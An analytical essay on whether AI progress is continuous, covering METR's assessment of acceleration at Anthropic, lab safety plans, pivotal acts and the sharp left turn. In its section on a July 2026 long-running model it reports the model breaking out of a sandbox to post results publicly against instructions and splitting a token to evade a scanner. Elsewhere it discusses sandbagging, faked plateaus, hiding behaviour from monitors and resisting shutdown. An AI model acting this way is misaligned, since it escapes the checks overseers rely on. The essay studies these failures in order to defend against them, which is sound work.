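There is reason to expect AI to solve many famous mathematical problems at around the same time. Problems become famous when good mathematicians fail to solve them for decades. Mathematicians have already solved the ones they could, so most of those still open are beyond the best people working in the usual way. A machine that improves steadily might solve none of these problems while it is weaker than those people and a great many soon after it overtakes them.

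The number of results also depends on how many attempts someone pays for. In October, OpenAI published 372 results on a single day, after giving its model about 4,000 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 worth of compute. If every attempt cost about the same, all the attempts together cost between $400,000 and $4 million. A company can quickly decide to spend that much, so part of the burst reflects a decision to try thousands of problems and publish the results together.

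Researchers could test for a true jump by giving the previous year's models thousands of attempts at the same problems and crediting partial results. If ability grew steadily, the older models should solve a few of the problems and get part of the way on others. If there was a jump, they should get nowhere, even on problems that the new model solves easily. A jump should also put the new model years ahead on many unrelated tests, by more than its extra compute or research effort can explain.

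AI progress in mathematics has passed through many intermediate stages. A few years ago, djbinder recalls, people mocked the best models because they could not reliably multiply numbers. The first gold medals came in July 2025, and the mathematician Daniel Litt says in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* that basically every leading model could then reach gold on the latest Olympiad. A conjecture about thirty years old was settled on 23 July 2026, and a 153-year-old one was settled a week later. OpenAI announced ten more results on 1 August.

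OpenAI's October results also show partial success. Leech and colleagues report that 63% of the 372 results were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases, but that the model got no publishable result on more than nine in ten of the problems posed. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model had not simply become good at searching for counterexamples. This looks much more like fast, continuous progress than a sudden jump.

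Progress has been very fast, though, even with many intermediate systems. Only sixteen months passed between AI's first Olympiad gold medals and its proof of the Riemann hypothesis. That was too short for anyone who needed two years to prepare for machines that outdo the best mathematicians.

### METR inside Anthropic

If AI causes a sharp turn by helping to improve itself, the first signs should appear inside the leading AI companies, where outsiders can rarely look. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, during which a small METR team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing.

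METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic thus made almost two years of progress in one, which puts it about eleven months ahead of its old trend. That is again far too little to count as a discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition.

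The estimate is sensitive to the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR suggested two explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its rivals may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

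METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Worldwide figures support this. Bogaart and colleagues report that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. This figure led the AI Futures Project to bring its forecasts forward.

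Whether Anthropic's chart shows a step or a steeper slope depends on which models it includes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could be read as a single step at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. That would fit a company that trained an unusually large model early and then returned to its old pace. When he adds the unreleased models, a single step no longer fits, and progress appears to have sped up.

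So the evidence for a lasting acceleration comes largely from models that outsiders cannot test. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers. METR had seen that evidence and was free to publish its conclusions, so its report is much stronger support than a company's own claims. But readers cannot check how well the redacted evidence supports the 80% figure.

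Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material, calculated how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers. Progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If each accounted for half of the earlier pace and compute kept growing as before, software would have to improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

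Software progress needs both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments grows no faster, making software progress two to three times faster requires speeding up the researchers' work by the square of that number, or four to nine times. Ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, which raises Cotra's estimate to perhaps ten times. Anthropic's employees informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

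The agreement is encouraging, but neither number is very reliable. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and the calculation assumes that extra thinking can replace experiments to a moderate degree. If thinking can replace experiments more easily than that, a much smaller speed-up would double progress.

Forecasters disagreed about how surprising this was. According to Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. Mowshowitz himself had expected a large effect and thought others should have too. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the acceleration was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. But if progress is 1.7 times as fast rather than the expected 1.3, that adds less than five months of progress over a year. The surprise was about the rate of progress, which forecasters can badly misjudge even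 when there is no jump.

Smooth progress did not lead people to recognise warning signs promptly either. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its models as of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If they are right, outsiders took almost four months to say publicly that the threshold had been crossed. With progress running at twice its old pace, that delay is equivalent to nearly eight months of progress at the old pace.

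### Evidence that fits both views

Much of this record is weak evidence for either side, because neither had ruled it out. Christiano expects broad ability to rise steadily, and Yudkowsky never denied that it would before the dangerous threshold. Sudden gains on single tests don't help decide between them either, because Christiano's argument is about what developers work hardest to improve. In 2026, that was AI's general usefulness far more than its skill at any particular puzzle.

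Growing revenue fits both views too. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Christiano would expect weaker systems to earn a lot of money before stronger ones arrive, but Yudkowsky has agreed that industries can do this.

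The growth rate could have risen even if no company sped up. Todd explains that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. If the slower company starts with 90% of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year while the faster one grows tenfold, total revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. The rate rises because the faster company makes up more of the total each year.

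The unevenness of AI's abilities is more informative. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees, including the two at the top of its index. In another Epoch AI experiment, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 broke into six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, but the researchers could not get the same result with Chrome. If general intelligence were a single capacity that a machine either has or lacks, we would expect fewer such mixtures of strength and weakness. Yudkowsky can answer that these machines still lack general intelligence, but that answer becomes less convincing as they prove famous theorems.

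METR's findings also favour the gradualists somewhat. AI that speeds up researchers perhaps tenfold, but cannot yet replace them, is the kind of intermediate system the gradualists predicted. Yudkowsky had not ruled out some help from AI, since his 2021 sketch of a takeoff included an AI that tentatively helped to build smaller ones. But a tenfold speed-up is much more than tentative help, so it seems fair to weight this evidence two to one in Christiano's favour, which would roughly cancel the Olympiad result.

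The economic forecast may turn out to be wrong. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano said in November that AIs could take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause. If a takeover happens that soon, world output will almost certainly not have doubled over four years beforehand. Yudkowsky would then have been right that the economy gives little warning, though Christiano would still have been right that AI passes through intermediate levels.

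## Building safety plans on the expectation of intermediate systems

If AI passes through intermediate levels, developers will at some point have systems strong enough to show what can go wrong but too weak for a mistake to be fatal. That gives them more than one try at alignment. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published safety plans that depend on AI passing through these levels.

Studying several intermediate systems makes developers much more likely to catch some flaws but doesn't help with others. Suppose each system has an independent 50% chance of revealing a flaw in the training method. The chance that five systems all fail to reveal it is 1/2⁵, or about 3%. But if the flaw appears only in a system able to take over, developers will miss it in all five, however carefully they look.

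Christiano, quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, agrees with Yudkowsky that developers must get alignment right on the first "critical" try. But he rejects the stronger claim that they can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before then, and he thinks Yudkowsky often conflates the two claims.

Intermediate systems might also help with alignment. In *Continuity Assumptions*, Kulveit describes bootstrapping, in which people align a system about as capable as themselves and then use it to keep its successors aligned. Each step is easier than aligning a superintelligence directly, but there are more steps to get wrong. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of success, all ten succeed only about 60% of the time. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* is more hopeful, because the first systems need not be perfectly aligned if they are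 good enough to help correct the faults in later ones, and errors would then shrink with each step instead of accumulating.

### Catching clumsy deception

Kulveit's main example is a developer who tests a model for deception throughout training. The tests are "tripwires", tasks that give the model a chance to deceive its overseers, or to turn on them once that seems safe. If the model starts to deceive while it is still bad at it, the overseers notice, and the developer slows or halts training.

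The developer now has a fairly general AI that has deceptive tendencies but cannot hide them. Researchers can test which alignment ideas work on it. They can also show it to people who doubted that an AI would deceive anyone, and Kulveit expects a real example to convince more of them.

The warning is reliable only while the model is bad at lying. If the model tells ten lies and overseers have a 50% chance of catching each one, they will almost certainly catch at least one. If they have only a 1% chance of catching each lie, they will catch any of the ten less than 10% of the time. So the developer has to test often enough that at least one test falls after the model starts lying and before it gets good at it.

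Training a model until it stops setting off the tripwires can be risky. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) warn that using a monitor as a training signal could lead an AI to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up. The alarms would stop in either case. A developer can reduce this danger by keeping some tests out of training.

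A model might also fake a plateau to hide how capable it is, as one commenter suggested. Kulveit's premise suggests that earlier models should have tried something similar and failed, since a model that can fake a plateau is already good at deception. This argument holds if the motive to deceive appears no later than the skill. But a model could become good at deception through ordinary work, such as writing thrillers or practising negotiation, and only later acquire a reason to deceive its developers, in which case its first real attempt would already be skilled.

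Developers therefore need to test what a model can do as well as what it ordinarily does. Shah and colleagues propose that a red team, a group assigned to attack the developer's defences, should prompt or retrain the model to attempt harm and see how far it gets. This can reveal a dangerous ability that the model would not ordinarily use. A model that deliberately underperformed might still pass, but it would have to resist training aimed at that ability.

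### OpenAI's change of mind

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published by early 2025, describes a change in the company's view of AGI. OpenAI used to expect a "discontinuous" moment when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

Expecting intermediate systems reverses what counts as caution. If a jump is coming, all developers can do is practise for it by treating today's systems as more dangerous than they appear. OpenAI says it took this approach in 2019, when it held back the language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. If progress is continuous, developers learn how to make the next system safe by watching people use the current one. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment, and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". On this view, holding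 a model back has a safety downside, because developers learn less and the public has less time to adapt. OpenAI describes the release of ChatGPT as a Rorschach test, which people who expected a jump saw as harmful to safety and people who expected continuous progress saw as a chance to learn.

OpenAI had some evidence that deployment was valuable. Its *Language model safety and misuse* reports that in two years of giving outside developers access to its models, misuse often took different forms from the ones the company had feared most.

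In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, two outsiders try to state the strongest version of OpenAI's case. They argue that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because researchers can then experiment on very powerful systems and governments can react to something they have seen. Delay may also make the eventual change more abrupt. If companies stop training larger models while chips keep improving, whoever resumes can take a much bigger step. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has made a similar argument for building AGI early.

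A commenter objected that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, since its speed depends mostly on the technology. OpenAI's releases can make the progress the public sees more gradual, but the company may still have far more advanced models internally. The argument is therefore a better reason for OpenAI to release the models it has than to build stronger ones sooner.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to the company's account of GPT-2. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, quotes him saying that the release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment. OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared lessons at each stage. Brundage, who was closely involved, said that none of this caution depended on expecting AGI to arrive in a jump.

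OpenAI's records support him. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* describes the release of versions with 124 million parameters in February 2019, 355 million in May and 774 million about three months later. In the meantime, researchers at Cornell found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. OpenAI also learned that programs for detecting machine-written text were only 90-something per cent accurate, and it thought they would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. It planned to release the full model of about 1.5 billion parameters a few months later, unless it changed its plans because of its partners' findings or misuse of the smaller version.

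These records cannot show what every employee believed in 2019. But a company that expected gradual progress would also have had good reason to release the small versions of GPT-2 first, so the release is a poor example of caution that makes sense only if a jump is coming.

Brundage was more worried about the lesson that OpenAI might draw. He thought the company was setting up a burden of proof under which it would keep releasing models unless critics had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. OpenAI is less one-sided in the rest of its statement. It accepts that some models may be too risky to release widely, and that it might test these in secure settings, offer them only to trusted users, or use them to make tools that it could release instead.

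Mowshowitz also defends the GPT-2 decision in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. Critics had demanded the whole model at once, in a form that anyone could copy, which would have made it impossible to recall. The fears about the model proved groundless, but he argues that iterative deployment is meant to test such fears while the developer can still turn the model off. He supports the method for now, but only if developers also use it to work out when to stop. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are small, and he doubted that OpenAI's systems would always meet that condition.

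### Google DeepMind's approximate continuity

Shah and colleagues assume that general AI ability will rise fairly steadily with compute, data and research effort, without large jumps, which they call "approximate continuity". They don't assume that it will rise steadily over calendar time. If AI researchers enabled a company to put two years' worth of inputs into a single month, ability could rise by two years' worth in that month and the assumption would still hold.

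The assumption lets Google DeepMind prepare for the abilities that could plausibly appear over the next several increases in scale and leave stronger ones for later. The plan can cope with some surprises, provided they meet three conditions:

- **Not too large.** A model does not go from completely unable to do a task to doing it reliably in one step.
- **Not too frequent.** Surprises are rare enough that the company can afford an emergency response to each one.
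- **Not too general.** The sudden gain is in a narrow skill, so that weaknesses elsewhere still limit what the model can do.

The evidence for the assumption is mostly that jumps have been rare in other technologies and that broad test scores are predictable. Shah and colleagues also searched the research on emergent abilities for cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct. They found only a few, including GPT-3 on mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a test chosen because it confused language models. In both cases training compute had risen about tenfold or more. A developer who doubled compute each time would have had at least three chances to notice the ability emerging, so whether the first condition holds depends partly on the developer.

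The third condition is the weakest. A narrow gain is harmless if the model still lacks several skills it needs to cause a disaster. But if the gain supplies the only missing skill, as in the ten-step break-in, it is enough to make the disaster possible. A developer therefore learns little from knowing that a jump is narrow unless they also know what else the model can do.

Surprises can also come from outside the company. Shah and colleagues give the example of someone finding a new way to get more out of models already on the market. Millions of users might then gain an ability that nobody had tested for safety, even though the developer had not changed the model.

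The plan covers systems that match or exceed the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Several dangers are either left for later or would require changes to the plan if they arose.

| What the plan does not prepare for | Reason given in 2025 |
|---|---|
| An AI whose goals drift as it learns during use | Models were still poor at this kind of learning |
| An AI that edits its own parameters | AI would do research much as humans do for the foreseeable future |
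| The new abilities of a superintelligence | Nobody yet knows what they would be |
| A new paradigm that replaces today's methods | Today's methods had a large lead, and a replacement would require a new plan |

The first reason has already weakened. Shah and colleagues cited ARC-AGI as evidence that models were poor at learning new things during use, but GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100% on its successor, ARC-AGI-3. Under the plan, developers should monitor this kind of learning so that they notice when drifting goals become a plausible danger. The score is a good reason to look at that danger again, though it doesn't show that any AI's goals are drifting.

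Postponing a danger also assumes that safety research will speed up along with everything else. *Can we safely automate alignment research* warns of disaster if AI greatly accelerates the development of stronger AI while safety work still depends on slow, scarce humans. Shah and colleagues expect both kinds of research to speed up at about the same rate at first, because they share tasks such as running experiments and preparing data. They do not know whether that will last, and would put more AI labour into safety if it does not.

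### Which comes first, danger or help

*A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* objects that a development can be predictable without being manageable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, published the response, but the staff member who wrote it was not speaking for the whole institute. OpenAI expects the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from the world of the 1500s, and expects the transformation to begin within a few years. The response argues that being able to predict centuries of change will not make it safe if it arrives in a few years.

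OpenAI said only that the change would start within a few years, so the response slightly overstates OpenAI's forecast. The objection still applies to Google DeepMind, whose assumption explicitly allows for extremely fast progress in calendar time. Google DeepMind answers that AI will help monitor AI and do safety research, so preparation will speed up too. That may be enough for writing tests and searching for flaws, but better models will not make a parliament pass laws a hundred times faster.

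The response's deeper objection to the hope that AI will help align its successors is that an AI strong enough to solve alignment may also be strong enough to cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows where these two thresholds are or whether there is any meaningful gap between them. One of Kulveit's commenters understands Yudkowsky to mean that the dangerous threshold comes first even in a slow takeoff, so an AI will be able to kill everyone before people and their AIs can do anything decisive to prevent it.

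The same commenter pointed out that people cannot safely test how an AI behaves when it has a real opportunity to kill everyone. They have to make this impossible during training and testing, then release the AI into a world where it is possible. The previous model may have been only slightly weaker, but if it had no such opportunity, its good behaviour is much less reassuring.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reports replies from defenders of OpenAI's approach, who argue that alignment research needs only a narrow AI and that people can check such research more easily than they can do it. If today's models are helpful and pose no threat of extinction, they may help build a system that is better at alignment and also poses no such threat.

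The weak point of this approach is checking the AI's work. Shah and colleagues note that a misaligned AI could sabotage alignment research in ways that are hard to detect, because the work is new. They propose two lines of defence, one to train an aligned model and another to limit the damage if that fails, and say only the first makes bootstrapping possible. Close monitoring may prevent a misaligned AI from causing a disaster, but it cannot make the AI do its best work on aligning its successor.

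*AI for AI safety* describes a "sweet spot" in which AI can radically improve safety but cannot yet disempower humanity, given the countermeasures in place. The essay does not assume that this period will occur or last long. Because it depends on countermeasures, people can extend it by strengthening their defences. No single AI can kill everyone today, and Kulveit similarly suggests trying to keep it that way as AI improves, so that safety never depends on one very powerful system being benevolent.

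The commenter thought this would be hard. People would need defences against an out-of-control AI that used tiny machines, nuclear war, plagues, attacks on the power grid, ecological collapse, captured weapons or information warfare, and each defence would have to be ready before an AI could launch the attack. Defenders also have to obey laws and would hesitate to give their own AIs access to military computers. If each of the seven defences has an independent 90% chance of being ready in time, all seven will be ready only 48% of the time. The commenter did not think people needed all seven, though. With the exception of the tiny machines, one failure would probably be survivable, and on that assumption the chance of being safe rises to about 80%. (The 90% is invented.)

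Whether danger comes before help therefore depends partly on how quickly institutions build defences, and not only on how AI improves. Recent evidence shows that AI can be seriously dangerous before it is superintelligent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, describes the first model that the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This is well short of being able to kill everyone, but safety plans can no longer assume that intermediate systems are harmless to practise on.

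### The long-running model of July 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when the company's staff began using a model that could work by itself for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI tested the model before allowing limited, monitored use inside the company.

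In one case, the model was looking for a faster way to train a small language model as part of a public contest. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the contest's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. The model was running in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep it off the internet. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one, and submitted its results to GitHub.

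In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting a password-like token in its code. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner never encountered the whole token. It told the user what it was doing and why.

OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions for longer, because it had found that its models tended to forget them during long tasks. A new monitor reviews whole sequences of actions, since each step can look acceptable by itself. It can pause a session until the user has looked at it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged that the ones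 they missed were all low in severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

This is close to what Kulveit described. An intermediate system misbehaved in a way its developers could see, and they stopped and learned something their earlier tests had not revealed. The episode is good evidence that testing before deployment is not enough, and that a small, monitored release can find what the tests miss. It also supports Mowshowitz's preference for closed deployment, since OpenAI could withdraw the model from its own staff far more easily than from the public.

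Even so, OpenAI could not undo everything. It quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it. That was harmless because the secret was a better way to train a small model. If the model had published a working cyberattack instead, closing the page an hour later would have done very little.

The replay is a weak test because OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to these same failures. The report also gives no figure for how many unwanted actions they caught. The model was open about its actions, at least in the case of the token, so the episode shows little about how well OpenAI would detect a model that tried to hide them.

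Kulveit's argument depends on the developer's willingness to stop, which has a little more support. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical level. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. OpenAI therefore stopped twice in one summer, despite competition and without being forced to by a catastrophe, but neither pause shows how long it would wait if its rivals kept going.

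None of this helps much in deciding whether a later failure could be fatal. Yudkowsky agrees that people can observe and correct early failures, so he would have expected an episode like this about as much as Christiano would. More such episodes would help only slightly. Suppose companies go through a hundred of these failures and none is fatal. If each had a 3% chance of being fatal, this would happen only about 5% of the time, so the true risk for failures of this kind is probably below 3%. But a stronger model may fail in a different way, and a fatal failure would leave nobody to record it. A more informative test of OpenAI's method would be whether its next long-running model produces fewer surprises, since the company could not have designed its safeguards around failures it had not yet seen.

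## Deciding which interventions count: single decisive acts or many small ones

Tests, monitors and short pauses, like those OpenAI used in the summer of 2026, each make AI a little less dangerous. Some people who work on AI risk doubt that any number of such measures can add up to safety. They expect that soon after the first AGI, somebody will build an AI that kills everyone, unless somebody else has made that impossible. So they look for a pivotal act, a single act that would prevent anyone from building such an AI. Others think this search distracts from most of the useful work, and that merely planning a pivotal act could make a catastrophe more likely.

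### What counts as pivotal

The term comes from *Pivotal act*, an article on Arbital, an alignment reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed a good deal. The article defines pivotal acts as actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later" and warns readers not to stretch the definition.

Arbital warns against stretching the term "pivotal act" because people are tempted to do so. Suppose a funder offers grants for AI safety, and a researcher wants to write about unemployment among lorry drivers because they know they can finish that paper. The researcher can argue that unemployment slows economic growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries are more likely to start an AI arms race. Every step may be true, but growth depends on so many other things that the drivers' jobs hardly affect it. Arbital rules out arguments of this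 kind, in which an action is one small input into a "large pool of goodness".

Arbital also compares AI research to dealing cards from a deck until an ace turns up. Red aces are good superintelligences and black aces are catastrophic ones. Arbital counts a card as pivotal if it changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red. It calls a card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% "highly desirable", but not pivotal.

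One of Arbital's positive examples is an AI that copies fifty researchers into computers and runs them 10,000 times as fast as a human brain. Each would have about 190 years to work on alignment in a single week. They might still fail, but their chances would be far better. A world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies is a borderline case. Curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis do not count, because the danger from AI would be the same afterwards.

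Kulveit's example of what the definition leaves out is a process with an 80% chance of getting 20% of AI developers a year to take safety seriously. If it works and persuades a fifth of the remaining developers each year, about two-thirds will take safety seriously after five years. It still fails Arbital's test, whatever its total effect, because the test applies to one action at a time. Each developer's attitude is one input among many, and no single year of persuasion decides the outcome. One could count the whole five-year programme as a single action, but then almost any large body of work would qualify, and the definition would lose its intended strictness.

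The test is a rule of thumb for people who cannot put solid numbers on each intervention, and Arbital concedes that nobody else would need it. The test is very useful because it makes people ask how a plan ends. One defender of the term said that many plans sound helpful but would not end the danger even if they all succeeded together. Delaying AGI by six years, for instance, is not enough unless somebody has another plan that will work in that time. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* says that most people learned the term from context and never read the Arbital article. Some of them had come to use it for any delay of a few years.

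### Critch's case against acting alone

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (April 2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch criticised the most aggressive version of the idea. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously believed that the first company to build a safe AGI should use it to shut down every other AGI project by force. The company might hack into its rivals' computers, send tiny robots to destroy their chips, run media campaigns against them, or threaten to do any of these things.

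Some advocates of a single decisive act reasoned that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the first developer let other projects continue, one of them would eventually build an unsafe AGI. They concluded that the first developer must destroy the others' hardware. Critch accepted both premises, except that he would have said "the world", rather than the first developer, lets the other projects continue. He rejected the conclusion because the developer does not have to do everything itself. Before it reaches AGI, it will probably have other surprising systems, which it can show to influential outsiders who did not believe such systems were possible. Those outsiders can then help regulate AI.

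This argument depends on continuity, because a system must be impressive enough to change a politician's mind while politicians can still act. If AI jumps straight from harmless to overwhelming, there will be no such system to demonstrate beforehand.

Critch's other argument does not depend on how AI develops. He thought that intending to carry out such an act does harm even if nobody ever does it. A company that plans to attack its rivals frightens them, so they race harder and take more risks. It also has to hire people willing to break into other companies' property, and such people may come to distrust each other as the company grows. If they ever get the weapon, they will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them. Critch still thought humanity should be able to shut down runaway AI hardware in an emergency, perhaps with electromagnetic pulses, but that AI companies should not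 be the ones planning to do it.

One commenter replied that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. The commenter wrote that most people who favour unilateral acts see no way to make the United Nations or anyone else care, and that they would agree with Critch if they shared his hopes for institutions. This part of the disagreement is therefore about governments rather than AI.

That June, Yudkowsky argued that there is no such thing as a weak pivotal act. Stopping everyone else from building AGI takes a great deal of power, so any AI that could do it would itself be dangerous. His example of a sufficiently strong act was to "burn all GPUs", the chips developers use to train AI. Critch agreed about the power required but concluded that no single actor should try.

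In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, published on 17 June, Critch proposed that many institutions could bring about an equally large change piece by piece. He imagined an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part. Critch thought the process would be safer and more practical than leaving everything to one laboratory, though he did not predict that humanity would manage it.

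Yudkowsky asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and he thought Critch's plan sounded milder only because it was vague. Other commenters said that any system able to recognise a rogue AI would be complicated enough for the AI to hack, and asked what an American system would do about a suspected rogue AI in Russia or China.

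These are serious problems with the immune system, and it would be no gentler if twenty governments built it. But Critch offered it as an illustration and asked readers to set aside whether it would be enough. A shared project also has an advantage relevant to Yudkowsky's questions, which is that each participating government can refuse or insist on changes. That matters a lot if the main worry is who controls the emitters.

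### Bensinger's objections and Kulveit's reply

Rob Bensinger of MIRI welcomed pivotal processes but objected to stigmatizing discussion of pivotal acts. Someone might think humanity will probably survive without a pivotal act but see a 10% chance that it will need one. If people in the field shun anyone who talks about such acts, nobody will have prepared for that 10%. Bensinger thought this person should promote pivotal processes and try to reduce the stigma around pivotal acts. He himself believed that most of humanity's hope lay in somebody carrying one out.

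He also noted that "safer" can mean either causing less harm oneself or reducing harm overall. When American regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the harm that bad tests could do, but the lack of tests did far more harm. In the same way, a company that refuses to attempt a pivotal act may be less likely to cause a disaster itself, but that will not help anyone if a less careful company causes one a year later.

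Kulveit replied that the idea of a pivotal act leads people to consider too narrow a range of powerful, separate actions. He thought the disagreement had two sources. One was how likely each person considered catastrophe without intervention, since someone who is almost sure of doom will be more willing to gamble. The other was the prior that *Continuity Assumptions* describes. He thought people like Bensinger gave a low prior to smooth changes of course through many acts and a high prior to sharp turns, good or bad. Because the priors differed so much, he expected the discussion to be unproductive.

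Bensinger thought this misdescribed him. He pointed out that what is likely to happen is a different question from what people need to do. A patient may die without an operation even if surgeons rarely perform it. Likewise, if humanity's only choices are a pivotal act and death, it needs the pivotal act even though history is mostly smooth.

This is correct, but base rates still help in judging whether those are the only choices and whether an attempt would work. A surgeon who has never seen the operation succeed, for example, should look harder for another treatment.

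Bensinger also denied that he started from a general belief in jumps. He wrote that nobody expects a washing machine to be continuous with a chariot, because they are different kinds of thing. He expected a sudden change because he thought AGI would contain new kinds of thinking rather than being a scaled-up version of the language models of 2022. His evidence was that abilities overlap. It is easier to build a machine that is good at physics and could learn chemistry than one that is good at physics but never could. Humans evolved no special brain machinery for any science, yet they can do all of them. Whether that makes AGI a separate invention or a further stage of existing systems depends on facts about AI, not on a universal prior about smoothness.

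He compared a pivotal act to a particular key for a particular lock, because a good outcome requires many specific things to go right. He also did not accept that such an act is a gamble by people with nothing to lose.

His last point was that complicated plans are hard to analyse and tend to accumulate points of failure. If a plan needs ten governments to act and each has an independent 90% chance of doing so, all ten will succeed only 35% of the time. A single institution with a 90% chance looks much better. But if the plan still works when up to three governments fail, it succeeds almost 99% of the time. The 90% is invented, and governments that copy each other's mistakes would do worse. Whether extra actors weaken or strengthen a plan therefore depends on whether they can cover for each other's failures.

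A critic of pivotal acts made a similar point about nuclear power plants, which engineers make safe mainly by adding many layers of protection, so that one failure does not spread. The critic granted that heroic firefighters might save a plant, and that armed police could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room in time. Whether layers could also provide most of the safety for AI depends on whether they would survive an opponent that, unlike a reactor, is intelligent.

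### The sharp left turn

Much of this rests on a forecast by Bensinger's colleague Nate Soares. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he predicted that at some point a team will train an AI whose abilities generalise far beyond its training, to fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. The AI would then be able to threaten the whole world more or less by itself, and its alignment would fail to generalise at the same moment. Soares calls this a sharp left turn.

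His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left many descendants, and it did so through hunger and a liking for sex. These worked well as long as apes could not reason about reproduction. When humans became able to reason about it, they invented condoms rather than starting to eat and have sex for the sake of having descendants. Their abilities carried over to new situations without the purpose for which evolution had in effect selected them.

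Soares imagines a company that trains an AI in many games and simulations. It teaches the AI to follow instructions, let its operators shut it down and answer moral questions correctly. Everything works, and the company concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI's abilities leap ahead, and it starts to resist shutdown and to deceive its operators when that is useful.

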